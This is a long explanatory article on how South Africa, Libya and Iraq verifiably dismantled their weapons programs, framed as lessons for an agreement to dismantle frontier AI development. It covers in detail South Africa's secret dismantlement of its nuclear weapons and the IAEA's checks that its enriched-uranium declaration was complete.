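# Verified Dismantlement of Weapons Programs in South Africa, Libya and Iraq, and What It Implies for AI

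## What it takes to dismantle a weapons program and prove it

Verified dismantlement means taking apart a state's weapons program while outsiders check the work, either as it happens or afterwards. Three states went through it between 1990 and 2004. South Africa scrapped a small nuclear arsenal, Libya gave up the equipment it had hoped to use to build nuclear weapons, and Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs on the orders of the United Nations Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which routinely checks that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use, verified the nuclear dismantlement in all three countries.

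Two practical problems recur in these cases: how to make a program hard to restart, and how outsiders can know that nothing stayed hidden. Any agreement to dismantle frontier AI development (the training of the most capable AI models of their time) would face both. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparative study of nuclear inspections, describes the IAEA's work in these three countries and North Korea as the most detailed record available of how verification works against a covert program. It distinguishes disarmament, which deals with finished weapons, from program dismantlement, which deals with the means of making them. Inspectors had to verify both only in South Africa, because it was the only one of the three countries with finished nuclear weapons.

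### The parts of a program

A weapons program is much more than its weapons. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divide a nuclear capability into fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), delivery vehicles, and the infrastructure and people behind them. A finer division makes it easier to follow what each country lost and what it kept:

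- the weapons themselves, with the missiles or aircraft that carry them
- the material that goes into them
- production equipment, some of it dual-use, meaning that it has civilian as well as military uses (precision machine tools are the standard example)
- the buildings that house the work
- designs and records, including software
- trained people
- suppliers, at home and abroad
- the wish to have the weapons at all

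Inspectors can count the items at the top of this list, but those further down are less tangible. Mayhew and his co-authors think it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a nuclear program, since the science is old and a determined state could reconstruct it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, is more hopeful. He treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for, and he points out that maintaining it takes a lot of effort. Somebody has to fund it, train recruits, refurbish the hardware and keep politicians interested. When that effort stops, the network starts to break down, and rebuilding it gets harder with time.

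The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The physics remains in textbooks, but the tacit knowledge of people who have done the work themselves can fade within a generation. Ritchie admits that his argument is speculative, since no long-established nuclear power has disarmed. His evidence comes from the decline of parts of the American weapons complex after the Cold War. He also separates a state's capacity to rebuild from its intent to do so, and the last item on the list is entirely a matter of intent, which inspectors cannot remove.

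The nuclear material is usually the hardest physical part of a nuclear weapon to obtain, and for South Africa, Libya and Iraq that meant enriching uranium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them using the slight difference in their mass. In a gas centrifuge, a gaseous uranium compound spins very fast, the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so a centrifuge plant links many of them together, each feeding the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts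 as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons normally use much higher enrichment. All three states tried to build uranium weapons, but only South Africa enriched enough uranium for one.

### Rebuild time and its slowest part

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argue in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London verification centre VERTIC, that no disarmament is irreversible in the dictionary sense, because a state with the will and the resources can always rearm. They instead propose a scale from steps that a state could readily reverse to steps that would be very costly and difficult to undo. A 2018 paper from an international partnership on disarmament verification, which Mayhew and colleagues summarize, added two measures, the time a rebuild would take and the likelihood that others would detect it.

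Time behaves differently from cost. Every part that a state has to replace adds to the bill, but it doesn't necessarily add to the wait. If the state can work on all the missing parts at once, then its rebuild time, counted from the decision to restart, is simply the time that the slowest part takes:

rebuild time = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

Each t is the number of months needed to replace one part, and t is zero for any part the state has kept. When one job must wait for another, as enrichment must wait for a plant to be built, their times add up and the chain counts as a single part.

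Suppose a hypothetical state could replace its assembly workshop in 4 months and its machine tools in 9, but would need 30 months to rebuild its enrichment plant and produce enough material. If inspectors demolished the workshop and removed the machine tools but left the plant and its stock of uranium, the state could restore its program in 9 months. If they instead eliminated only the plant and the stock, it would need 30 months. Demolishing the workshop as well would add no further delay, since the state would rebuild it while waiting for the plant.

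The slowest part can also change. If the invented state found a foreign seller of ready-made HEU, the 30 months would no longer count, and the machine tools would again be the slowest part, at 9 months. If its engineers had meanwhile retired or emigrated, training new ones might take longer than anything else. The accuracy of a rebuild-time estimate therefore depends on what the estimator knows about suppliers and people.

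Cliff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the technical side. A state that dismantles its warheads but keeps the factories can readily reverse the process, and what happens to the uranium and plutonium from the warheads matters most. They add that the order of dismantlement matters too. If a state leaves its plants and material until last, most of them will still be there if a new leadership changes course a year after the last weapon is scrapped. Starting on them years earlier would make a quick return to weapons far harder.

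They also want to keep irreversibility separate from verification, although diplomats habitually pair the two. Inspectors may detect a rebuild, and the fear of detection may deter one, but inspectors cannot physically stop it, so other governments need penalties ready. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) instead presents the two as deeply linked. In practice, they do depend on each other. A rebuild time of 30 months gives other governments a chance to react only if somebody notices early, and noticing early helps little if the state needs just three weeks to rebuild.

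### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors normally begin with a declaration, in which the state lists what it has or used to have. The declaration is correct if it matches what inspectors find, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant.

Checking a declaration's correctness is a finite job. If a state declares twelve drums of uranium in a certain building, inspectors go there, count and weigh the drums, take samples and compare the results with the list. To check completeness, they have to look for a thirteenth drum, which could be anywhere in the country and may not exist. Finding one would show at once that the declaration was incomplete, but failing to find one proves little, because inspectors can rule out only the places they have searched.

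The IAEA learned from Iraq that inspecting what a state declares can miss a weapons program. Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognized nuclear powers, renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards. Inspectors had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program elsewhere. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) traces the reforms that followed. The most important was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an add-on agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places beyond the declared sites. The paper contrasts this with South Africa, where the IAEA received "any time, anywhere" access to establish that the country had declared everything. Verifying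 that a declaration is complete takes more access than verifying that it is correct, and a state may have legitimate secrets in the places that inspectors ask to see.

Even with such access, verification provides only a degree of confidence. The IAEA accepts in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and promises "credible assurances" instead. Its strongest finding about a country, known as the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities.

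Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they test completeness indirectly, by looking for inconsistencies in the evidence. They can compare purchase orders with the machines they have found, one engineer's account with another's, or, as in South Africa, the uranium-235 that went into a plant with what came out. These checks depend on surviving evidence. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in all three countries, gives as his first lesson in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nothing should be destroyed before a thorough analysis. Unilateral destruction, in which a state destroys its own weapons or records with no inspector present, harms even an honest state because it removes the state's best means of proving its honesty.

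### Ways of disposing of what is found

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms for Iraq, allowed for the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of banned items. States that disarm by choice often prefer to convert such items to civilian use.

Destruction works for buildings and equipment because inspectors can crush a centrifuge or blow up a factory and easily see the result. It does not work for uranium, which is still uranium afterward. Destruction can also erase evidence. According to Kelley, inspectors in Iraq feared that their mission might end within months, so they hurried to destroy centrifuge rotors and lost the chance to trace how the Iraqi designs had developed.

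Shipping an item abroad puts it out of the state's reach and leaves it intact for study. In 1994 the United States took about 600 kilograms of HEU out of Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire. Another country must agree to accept the material, and it may not. In 1993, environmental groups in France and Russia objected to taking in Iraq's HEU, which they regarded as nuclear waste. Removal also leaves in place the people who could build a replacement.

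Rendering an item harmless means making it unusable for weapons without getting rid of it. HEU is fairly simple to render harmless. Technicians downblend it, mixing it with natural or depleted uranium until its enrichment is too low for a weapon. The state would then have to enrich the material again, and how long that takes depends on whether it still has an enrichment plant. Plutonium, the other material for nuclear weapons, can't be diluted this way, because nearly every mixture of its isotopes could be used in one. Machinery can be harder to neutralize than it looks. When North Korea agreed to disable equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, the steps were meant to delay a restart by about a year, which Cliff and colleagues regard as hardly irreversible.

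Conversion keeps a building, machine or material but changes its purpose. It is inexpensive and leaves the state with something useful, but because the state still has the item, confidence that it won't be used for weapons again depends almost entirely on continued monitoring. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under IAEA safeguards and used it to produce medical isotopes.

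The IAEA may stop monitoring nuclear material once the state has used it up, diluted it beyond any relevant nuclear use, or made it practically impossible to recover. How difficult recovery must be to meet the last condition is unsettled. Mayhew and colleagues (2025) report that experts met in 1989 to draw up technical criteria but could not define "uneconomic to recover".

### The three cases

South Africa's weapons program ran from 1970 to 1991, by Kelley's dating, and produced seven nuclear explosive devices. (*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* counts six usable bombs.) The government ordered the dismantlement itself and completed it in secret by 1991, the year South Africa joined the NPT. Because South Africa built the weapons before it joined, it had not violated the treaty. Membership required it to declare its nuclear material, including a large stock of HEU, but not to explain what the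 HEU had been for. The government did not reveal the bombs until 1993. The legal basis for investigating them was South Africa's invitation to the IAEA, which offered full access to every site connected with the former program and case-by-case access to other places.

Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. It had secretly bought thousands of centrifuge components, largely through the Pakistani smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, and drawings for a nuclear device that it said it had never used. In October 2003 the United Kingdom and others intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. That December, after secret talks with the British and American governments, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear program and its other weapons of mass destruction, and the nuclear equipment left the country within months. Libya made the decision itself, but under heavy pressure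 and with the recent invasion of Iraq in mind. It had breached its safeguards agreement and, as an NPT member, had to account to the IAEA for its nuclear material. Access to everything else, such as missile factories and explosives plants, depended on Libya's consent, and no Security Council resolution required Libya to grant it.

Iraq was forced to disarm. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition with UN backing drove it out early the next year, and on 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. The resolution required Iraq to accept the elimination of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. Iraq had a large hidden program to make a nuclear weapon but had not finished one. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, for the chemical, biological and missile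 work, and gave the nuclear work to a special IAEA unit, the Action Team. Iraq could not choose the inspectors' nationalities, limit their equipment or set an end date. Kelley estimates that the nuclear work alone took roughly 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, compared with about 30 for the weapon inspections in Libya. Inspections stopped in 1998, resumed in late 2002 and ended with the American-led invasion of March 2003.

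Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. They voluntarily gave up far more of them than South Africa ever built, and joined the NPT. Kelley leaves all three out of his comparison because no international body systematically verified the disarmament. The IAEA now applies safeguards to their nuclear activities, but their experience offers little evidence on how outsiders can check that a weapons program is gone.

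## How South Africa took apart its own nuclear weapons

When F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989, the country had six finished nuclear devices and the uranium for a seventh. The state-run Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched uranium at a pilot plant, the Y Plant, next to its research centre at Pelindaba near Pretoria. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, turned the uranium into bombs in a windowless building called Circle, about 15 kilometres away. De Klerk ended the program within two years and disclosed it to the public a year and a half later.

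### Why de Klerk changed course

South Africa's bombs were meant only to get the United States to help if the country was attacked. South Africa was fighting in Angola against forces that Cuba and the Soviet Union supported, and because of apartheid its leaders expected no help from the West. Their 1978 strategy was to neither confirm nor deny that they had nuclear weapons. If an attack threatened South African territory, they would tell the United States in private, and if that brought no help, they would announce the bombs or test one underground.

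By 1989 the threat was receding. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, neighbouring Namibia was on its way to independence, and the Cold War was ending. Stumpf, who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that carried out the dismantlement, gives the official reasoning in *Birth and Death of the South African Nuclear Weapons Programme* (1995). He writes that with the external threat gone, the weapons had become superfluous and could become a liability, while joining the NPT now offered real advantages because the government was also starting to reform apartheid.

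*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of foreign pressure on South Africa, describes the role of sanctions. Other governments had condemned apartheid and the nuclear program together for so long that South African leaders saw little to gain from conceding on one alone. De Klerk told his cabinet in December 1989 that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but should negotiate before outside pressure left it no choice. President George H. W. Bush lifted major American sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, although all the formal conditions for lifting them concerned political reform.

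The same study accepts the common view that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC). Stumpf's account omits this motive, as an official's account might. The government's actions only partly fit this view. It destroyed the drawings, which a new government would have needed, but left hundreds of kilograms of HEU in the country. However, Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) mentions reports that the AEC was trying to sell the HEU abroad before the 1994 election, which the AEC denied.

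Few people in the military wanted the bombs, which also helped. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, found little sign that the armed forces had ever planned to use them. By his account, a safety defect left South Africa without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988. The government capped the arsenal at seven weapons in 1985, and the military did not object when de Klerk gave it up.

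### Taking the weapons apart

De Klerk asked for a dismantlement plan soon after he took office, and approved one in November 1989. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reproduces the instructions he gave to Stumpf's committee. The committee was to dismantle the six devices, melt down the HEU from them and from the unfinished seventh, and return all of it to the AEC. It also had to clean and convert Armscor's buildings, destroy every component and all the technical information, close the Y Plant, and advise on when to join the NPT.

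The AEC closed the Y Plant in February 1990, and de Klerk confirmed his orders in writing on the 26th. Officials estimated the whole job would take about 18 months. They spent five of those months on planning and opened the first bomb in July.

*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) describes two ways to dismantle the devices, each of which was built in two halves. Engineers could dismantle one half of every device first, which would disable the whole arsenal early, or finish one device before starting the next. De Klerk chose the second way, which was slower and left South Africa with a working weapon until the last one was dismantled. Closing the enrichment plant first, as Cliff and colleagues would later recommend, made it hard to restart production, but dismantling the bombs one at a time kept some of them usable for as long as possible.

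*South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1994), a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, describes the work at Circle. Engineers took the HEU out of each device, melted it, cast it into ingots and drove the ingots to Pelindaba at night. Soldiers guarded the road at first, but residents noticed them, and one demanded to know what was going on. Armscor then withdrew the guards, and later shipments attracted less attention.

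The last HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT eight weeks earlier, so de Klerk's later statement that it had dismantled everything before joining was not quite true. The HEU did arrive ten days before South Africa's IAEA safeguards agreement took effect. Workers then stripped Circle's uranium rooms, removing walls and breaking up the concrete floor, until radiation fell to background levels. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted the place clean enough that they could deny the program had ever existed.

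### Why they kept it secret

The NPT did not oblige South Africa to admit to its former weapons. PPNN's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), a paper from a workshop held days after the disclosure, lists further reasons for the silence. The country was in the middle of a political transition, and the IAEA was busy in Iraq, where inspectors were blowing up buildings. South African officials feared that inspectors would do the same in their country.

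That fear may well explain why they said nothing in 1991, but it cannot have started the policy of secrecy. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* quotes a letter of 17 November 1989 in which a foreign affairs official summarized an AEC meeting about joining the treaty. The AEC expected inspectors to find traces of 95 percent enriched uranium at the Y Plant even after three years of cleaning, so it proposed to admit enriching uranium but deny building weapons. An AEC document of February 1990 made this denial part of the main objective of the dismantlement. The Foreign Affairs article lists the Iraqi inspections among the committee's reasons for secrecy in November 1989, but the first nuclear inspectors did not reach Iraq until May 1991.

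The plan worked for a while. In October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA an inventory that included the HEU, but did not say what the HEU had been for. The inspectors did not ask, so, as Stumpf later put it, "we never had to lie." They were trying to establish whether the inventory was complete.

Domestic politics then made the secret hard to keep. News of the HEU leaked to the press, and from late 1992 the ANC pressed the government to reveal what it had done. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to investigate.

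### Two accounts of when it ended

Stumpf says that the dismantling was "essentially complete" towards the end of June 1991. But Kelley says the engineers removed only the HEU that year and left the rest of the weapons intact, in storage at Circle, in case South Africa wanted to return to an active program. He says the government did not decide to break them up until 1993.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as dismantled. If it means that no bomb could still explode, Stumpf's date of June 1991 is right to within a few months. But his own committee had orders to destroy every component and all the technical information, and by that standard June 1991 is far too early. Albright, who had sent Armscor written questions, reports that the main non-nuclear components, detailed drawings and photographs still existed after the HEU was removed, and that the destruction of many of them began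 in 1992.

This supports Kelley on the delay, but Albright describes leftover components where Kelley describes whole weapons, and he mentions no hedge. Kelley saw the sites, but only in 1993, when the parts were already in pieces. His 2020 history relies heavily on memory because the IAEA had lost or destroyed nearly all its detailed records of the visits. In his own list of key findings, he writes that South Africa dismantled the devices in 1991. It is fairly safe to conclude that much of the hardware outlasted South Africa's entry into the NPT by a year or more. It is much less certain that anyone kept it on purpose so that South Africa could reverse its decision.

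### The auditor and what he did not see

De Klerk had appointed an independent auditor, Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor who reported directly to him. On paper, Mouton was to oversee the dismantling of the devices, the return of the HEU, the destruction of all the hardware and the clean-up of the buildings, according to PPNN.

Kelley writes that in practice Mouton largely confined himself to the highly enriched uranium (HEU). The HEU mattered most, and Kelley thinks Mouton handled it well. It was also the easiest part to audit, because Circle's staff had always weighed it to a tenth of a gram when it left the vault and again when it came back, which gave Mouton precise figures. The other components had no such system, and Mouton did not oversee their destruction or that of the technical documents.

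According to Kelley's timeline, Mouton certified on 23 March 1993 that the program had been destroyed. The next day, de Klerk told parliament that all the hardware and design information was gone. But Barletta and Ellington record that officials were still destroying the last papers on nuclear policy that day, and the destruction of minor components continued into 1994. Mouton could assure de Klerk that the uranium had gone where the president had ordered. Everyone else had to take the two men's word for it until the IAEA's inspectors arrived.

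Those inspectors found the dismantlement untidy. The engineers had cut up steel parts so that nobody could use them again, but had kept the pieces, which could have served as patterns for new parts. Other metal parts were in storage undamaged. Kelley recalls stray components in the workshops and gauges in the measurement laboratory months after the official end. The engineers in charge had paid little attention to computers and computer codes and spent little time on the AEC's files. One drawing from the weapons research appeared in a sales brochure as a sample of what a milling machine could do.

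Circle kept a full set of manufacturing records for each device, from its construction to its destruction, so that outsiders would have evidence that the weapons had been real and were gone. About 12,000 other documents were destroyed, according to South African History Online. The Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that their loss makes many claims about the program hard to check, especially those about the extent of Israel's involvement.

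### What South Africa kept

The HEU was the most important thing South Africa kept. Albright estimates that the Y Plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent over its lifetime, and that each device held about 55 kilograms. The AEC wanted to keep the HEU to fuel SAFARI-1, a research reactor at Pelindaba that could produce medical isotopes. The AEC estimated that selling the HEU would bring in a one-time 15 million rand, while the isotopes would earn 400 to 500 million over ten years. The ANC was also suspicious of any sale made before it could take part in the decision.

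Much of the bomb uranium is still in South Africa. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) put the country's holdings at several hundred kilograms and reported that South Africa now regards them as a strategic national asset. The news site BusinessTech, in *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives*, puts the remaining bomb uranium at roughly 220 kilograms. That would be enough for four devices of the old design, at 55 kilograms each. In August 2024 the minister responsible, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the country still had a stockpile and had declared it to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). He said its enrichment level was classified.

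The United States has tried to get the material out of the country or into a safer form. In 2011 South Africa returned 6.3 kilograms of HEU that the United States had originally supplied, but it refused to give up its own, although President Barack Obama raised the matter with President Jacob Zuma. American officials worried mainly about theft. In November 2007 armed men had broken through the fence at Pelindaba, reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee before escaping, though they did not get to the uranium.

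The people and machines also stayed in the country, but were scattered. About 1,000 people had worked on the program over its lifetime. Armscor's nuclear sites began shedding staff in 1991, and many of the best-qualified engineers left for other jobs. Much of the specialized equipment went to an ammunition company next door, along with a few key employees, and some went to a state aircraft firm. Somchem, the explosives plant near Cape Town where the bomb work had begun in the 1970s, still had test facilities, computer codes and experienced specialists. Kelley thinks it was far more interesting for a future program than the factories that had built the bombs.

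### How long a rebuild would have taken

South Africa's own history offers a rough way to estimate this, because the dates show how long each part took the first time.

| Part | Time it first took | What was left after March 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| HEU for one device | 1971 to late 1979, from the start of building the Y Plant | The HEU stock, under IAEA seal |
| A bomb factory and its first device | 1980 to 1982 | Converted buildings, with tools and some staff at other companies |
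| A deliverable model that met Armscor's standards | 1982 to August 1987 | Some parts, codes and records, and what the engineers remembered |

Enrichment was by far the slowest step, taking more than eight years. If South Africa had sold its HEU as well as closing the Y Plant, enrichment would have taken up most of the time needed to rebuild, even if it went faster the second time. Because South Africa kept the HEU, it could have skipped enrichment, and the slowest remaining step would have been making the bombs. Armscor had once gone from an empty site to a first device in about two years. In 1993 it would have started with buildings, tools and people who had done the job before, so a crude device within about a year seems plausible.

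Rebuilding a reliable weapon would have taken longer if key people had left. The original team spent most of the five years to August 1987 solving engineering problems, including the safety defect, and a new team might have had to solve them again. Before 1993, rebuilding could have been much faster. If Kelley is right that the weapons were intact apart from their HEU, Armscor needed only to recast and machine the uranium, which suggests a matter of months. All these estimates are inferred from dates and could be well off.

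South Africa could not easily have done any of this unnoticed. By 1993 the HEU was in vaults under IAEA seals, and PPNN reports that inspectors visited at least once a month. If South Africa had broken the seals, other governments would have had perhaps several months' warning before the first bomb was ready, far less than the years they would have had if the HEU had been removed.

The HEU is still at Pelindaba, but an engineer who was 35 when de Klerk took office turned 70 in 2024. The slowest part of rebuilding the weapons would now probably be training people to replace those who knew how to make them.

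## How the IAEA tested whether South Africa had declared everything

On 30 October 1991, South Africa gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all the nuclear material in the country a month earlier. Inspectors arrived in November to do the routine check that the list was correct. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, had also made the less usual request to verify that the list was complete.

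The IAEA spent months counting, weighing and sampling to check that South Africa's initial report was correct. Most of the South African plants used home-grown technology that the IAEA had never inspected, so the two sides held a joint seminar to explain their methods to each other. Three of the IAEA officials involved, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, write in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) that the initial report contained several errors, which they had expected and which South Africa corrected.

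To check that South Africa's declaration was complete, the inspectors had to work out how much HEU the country had ever made. All of it came from the Y Plant, where workers had already removed the machinery for the final stages of enrichment.

### Fifteen years of records

Safeguards agreements require a state to keep plant records for only five years, but the AEC still had many going back to the mid-1970s. It first offered the Y Plant's operating records, which the inspectors thought insufficient. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC then added the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, details of imported uranium, and the figures for missing material it had calculated for its own financial audits. It also opened the records of the Z Plant, a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station.

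Several of these records described the same events. Operators had noted how much uranium they fed in, which sections of the plant were running, how much power they used and how much product they sent on to the next building. To hide a batch of HEU, somebody would have had to change all the records consistently. The inspectors sampled the records at random and closely examined the periods when output had risen or fallen sharply.

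The team also checked whether the whole archive had been forged. Perricos, who headed the team, says in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that the FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and that their results agreed with the dates on the records. A colleague who had worked through the records with a hand calculator never doubted them, because he had come to recognize the quirks of the individual operators.

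Even records that really date from the period can contain false figures. But an operator writing in 1982 had little reason to deceive inspectors, because South Africa was then refusing to let any into the plant.

### The uranium-235 balance

An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying them. Over the plant's lifetime, therefore, the uranium-235 that went in must equal the uranium-235 that came out:

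uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted waste + uranium-235 in losses

The feed is usually natural uranium. The depleted waste is what remains after the plant has extracted some of the uranium-235, and the losses include material stuck in pipes and filters. If the AEC had kept back some HEU, the right-hand side would be too small by the amount of uranium-235 in that HEU.

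Small errors in measuring the waste matter because there is so much of it. Suppose a plant has left 400 tonnes of depleted uranium with a true enrichment of 0.45 percent, and inspectors measure it as 0.46 percent. The error is 0.01 percent of 400,000 kilograms, so they will credit the waste with 40 kilograms of uranium-235 that it does not contain. The operator could have hidden that much uranium-235 in HEU and the accounts would still balance. This is more than the IAEA's significant quantity, its accounting threshold for a discrepancy that matters, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU.

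The real measurements were much worse. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium carefully, but it had never accurately weighed or analysed the waste, which it regarded as nearly worthless. Cochran (1994), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives the details in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. He put the waste at about 371 tonnes, in some 600 cylinders. Operators had filled each cylinder in layers, and the enrichment of the waste had varied over the years from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The AEC estimated the average enrichment at 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 0.071 percentage points, seven times the error in the invented example.

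Across 371 tonnes, one standard deviation comes to about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. The AEC published the figure for two standard deviations, which was 526 kilograms, or 21 significant quantities. The true value should fall within two standard deviations about 95 percent of the time.

### What the inspectors concluded

In September 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the balances of both plants, without giving its size. It also reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Both statements could be true because the waste measurements were so poor that a gap could easily appear when nothing was missing. A perfect match would also have been weak evidence that the inventory was complete.

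Some of the inspectors' other findings that year were also weaker than they sounded. Acting on outside information, they visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a metal shed with a large concrete ramp on its floor. Their hosts said the air force used the shed for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported finding no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. They also visited Building 5000, an isolated building at Pelindaba that the AEC described as an abandoned general-purpose research facility.

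South Africa later admitted that Vastrap had two shafts for underground nuclear tests. According to Albright's 1994 account for ISIS, Armscor put a shed over one of them in the 1980s to hide an inspection of the shaft, and scientists used Building 5000 to test the uranium for the first bomb. The IAEA's finding was accurate, since nobody had ever set off a bomb at Vastrap. South Africa had no duty to declare Vastrap or Building 5000.

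The inspectors made four more visits over the following year and substantially narrowed the Y Plant's discrepancy. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the most useful records concerned HEU that workers had recovered from the plant after it closed. The IAEA stated in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the uranium feed, and that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

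The second conclusion had much better support. In the PNNL interviews, the inspector who assessed the Y Plant says a uranium-235 balance could not really be done, because almost all the material was in the waste. He reconstructed the plant's production instead. The daily records gave him the number of working sections, the rate of feed, and the enrichment of what went in and came out. He used these to estimate what the plant could have made over 15 years, then subtracted losses, including those from chemical reactions inside the plant. He gave his figure before he learned what South Africa had declared.

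He made his estimate without seeing the declaration, so it could not sway him. But he relied on the AEC's records and its scientists, and he says he would have had no chance of understanding the plant's chemistry without the scientists' help. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, thinks it is probably impossible to determine a plant's capacity to within 10 percent from evidence that its owner could not have falsified. A 10 percent error in estimating the Y Plant's lifetime output would amount to more than enough HEU for one bomb.

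The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* says instead that the figures agreed because the IAEA had now counted previously unreported HEU from the bombs. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 report, in which the IAEA found that all the weapons HEU had gone back to the AEC and was under safeguards when the safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991.

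The Z Plant's discrepancy took longer to resolve and turned out to be a bookkeeping error. For one period, the accounts had used inaccurate standard values for the uranium-235 in the waste, while the operating records showed that much more had gone into it. Inspectors measured samples of the stored waste and found that the operating records were right.

Thousands of waste drums also sat on a hill at Pelindaba, containing old filters, scrap and uranium deposits. Perricos recalls that the hill was full of cobras, and that taking a proper random sample was difficult because it might include the last drum in the last row. Measuring the drums took years. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, reports that the measurements slightly increased the declared stock of HEU. The initial report was therefore technically incomplete, though by a small amount and with no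 sign that anyone had meant to hide the material.

### Cochran's independent estimate

South Africa kept the size of its HEU stock secret, and the IAEA respected this. Cochran tried to work out the stock's size from figures the AEC had released and the mass of the waste, which he had learned from other sources.

A kilogram of natural uranium contains 7.11 grams of uranium-235. Since a kilogram of the waste still held 4.56 grams on average, about 2.55 grams had gone into the product. Cochran excluded the waste from starting up the plant and from making reactor fuel, which left about 295 tonnes. At 2.55 grams per kilogram, the HEU would have contained roughly 750 kilograms of uranium-235, and his fuller calculation gave 758. If all the HEU had been 90 percent enriched, it would have weighed 843 kilograms, plus or minus 52.

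The AEC had also said that its uncertainty of 526 kilograms was more than five times the discrepancy, so the discrepancy was less than 105 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran guessed that it was more than 88 kilograms, because otherwise the AEC would probably have said "more than six times". Subtracting the discrepancy left about 662 kilograms of uranium-235 that South Africa had presumably declared, equivalent to 735 kilograms of 90 percent HEU, plus or minus 53. The missing uranium would have been enough for about two more bombs.

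The AEC maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the waste and that better measurements would show this. Cochran replied that better measurements could just as easily show that more was missing, and he urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to measure the waste again.

His margins of about 50 kilograms cover only the uncertainty in his assumptions about start-up and reactor fuel, not the error in the waste measurements. When he includes that error, he estimates that the HEU should have contained 758 kilograms of uranium-235, plus or minus 526. The AEC's remark about the discrepancy dates from July 1993, and the gap that the IAEA accepted that September may have been smaller.

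Albright's later figures are close to Cochran's. He estimates that the Y Plant produced about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 percent, which would contain some 670 kilograms of uranium-235. South Africa had blended part of this into reactor fuel and still had a little over 800 kilograms of HEU in 1991.

Even excellent measurements of the waste might not have settled the matter. Sharp studied a method that uses uranium-234, a rare isotope whose concentration in the waste depends partly on how highly the plant enriched its product. He calculates that if inspectors know exactly what went into a simple plant, they can estimate the mass of 90 percent HEU to within about 13 percent. For Cochran's 843 kilograms, that is an uncertainty of about 110 kilograms, again enough for two bombs. South Africa would have been harder, because its uranium came from more than 20 mines and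 the amount of uranium-234 varies from mine to mine.

### Checking that the bombs were gone

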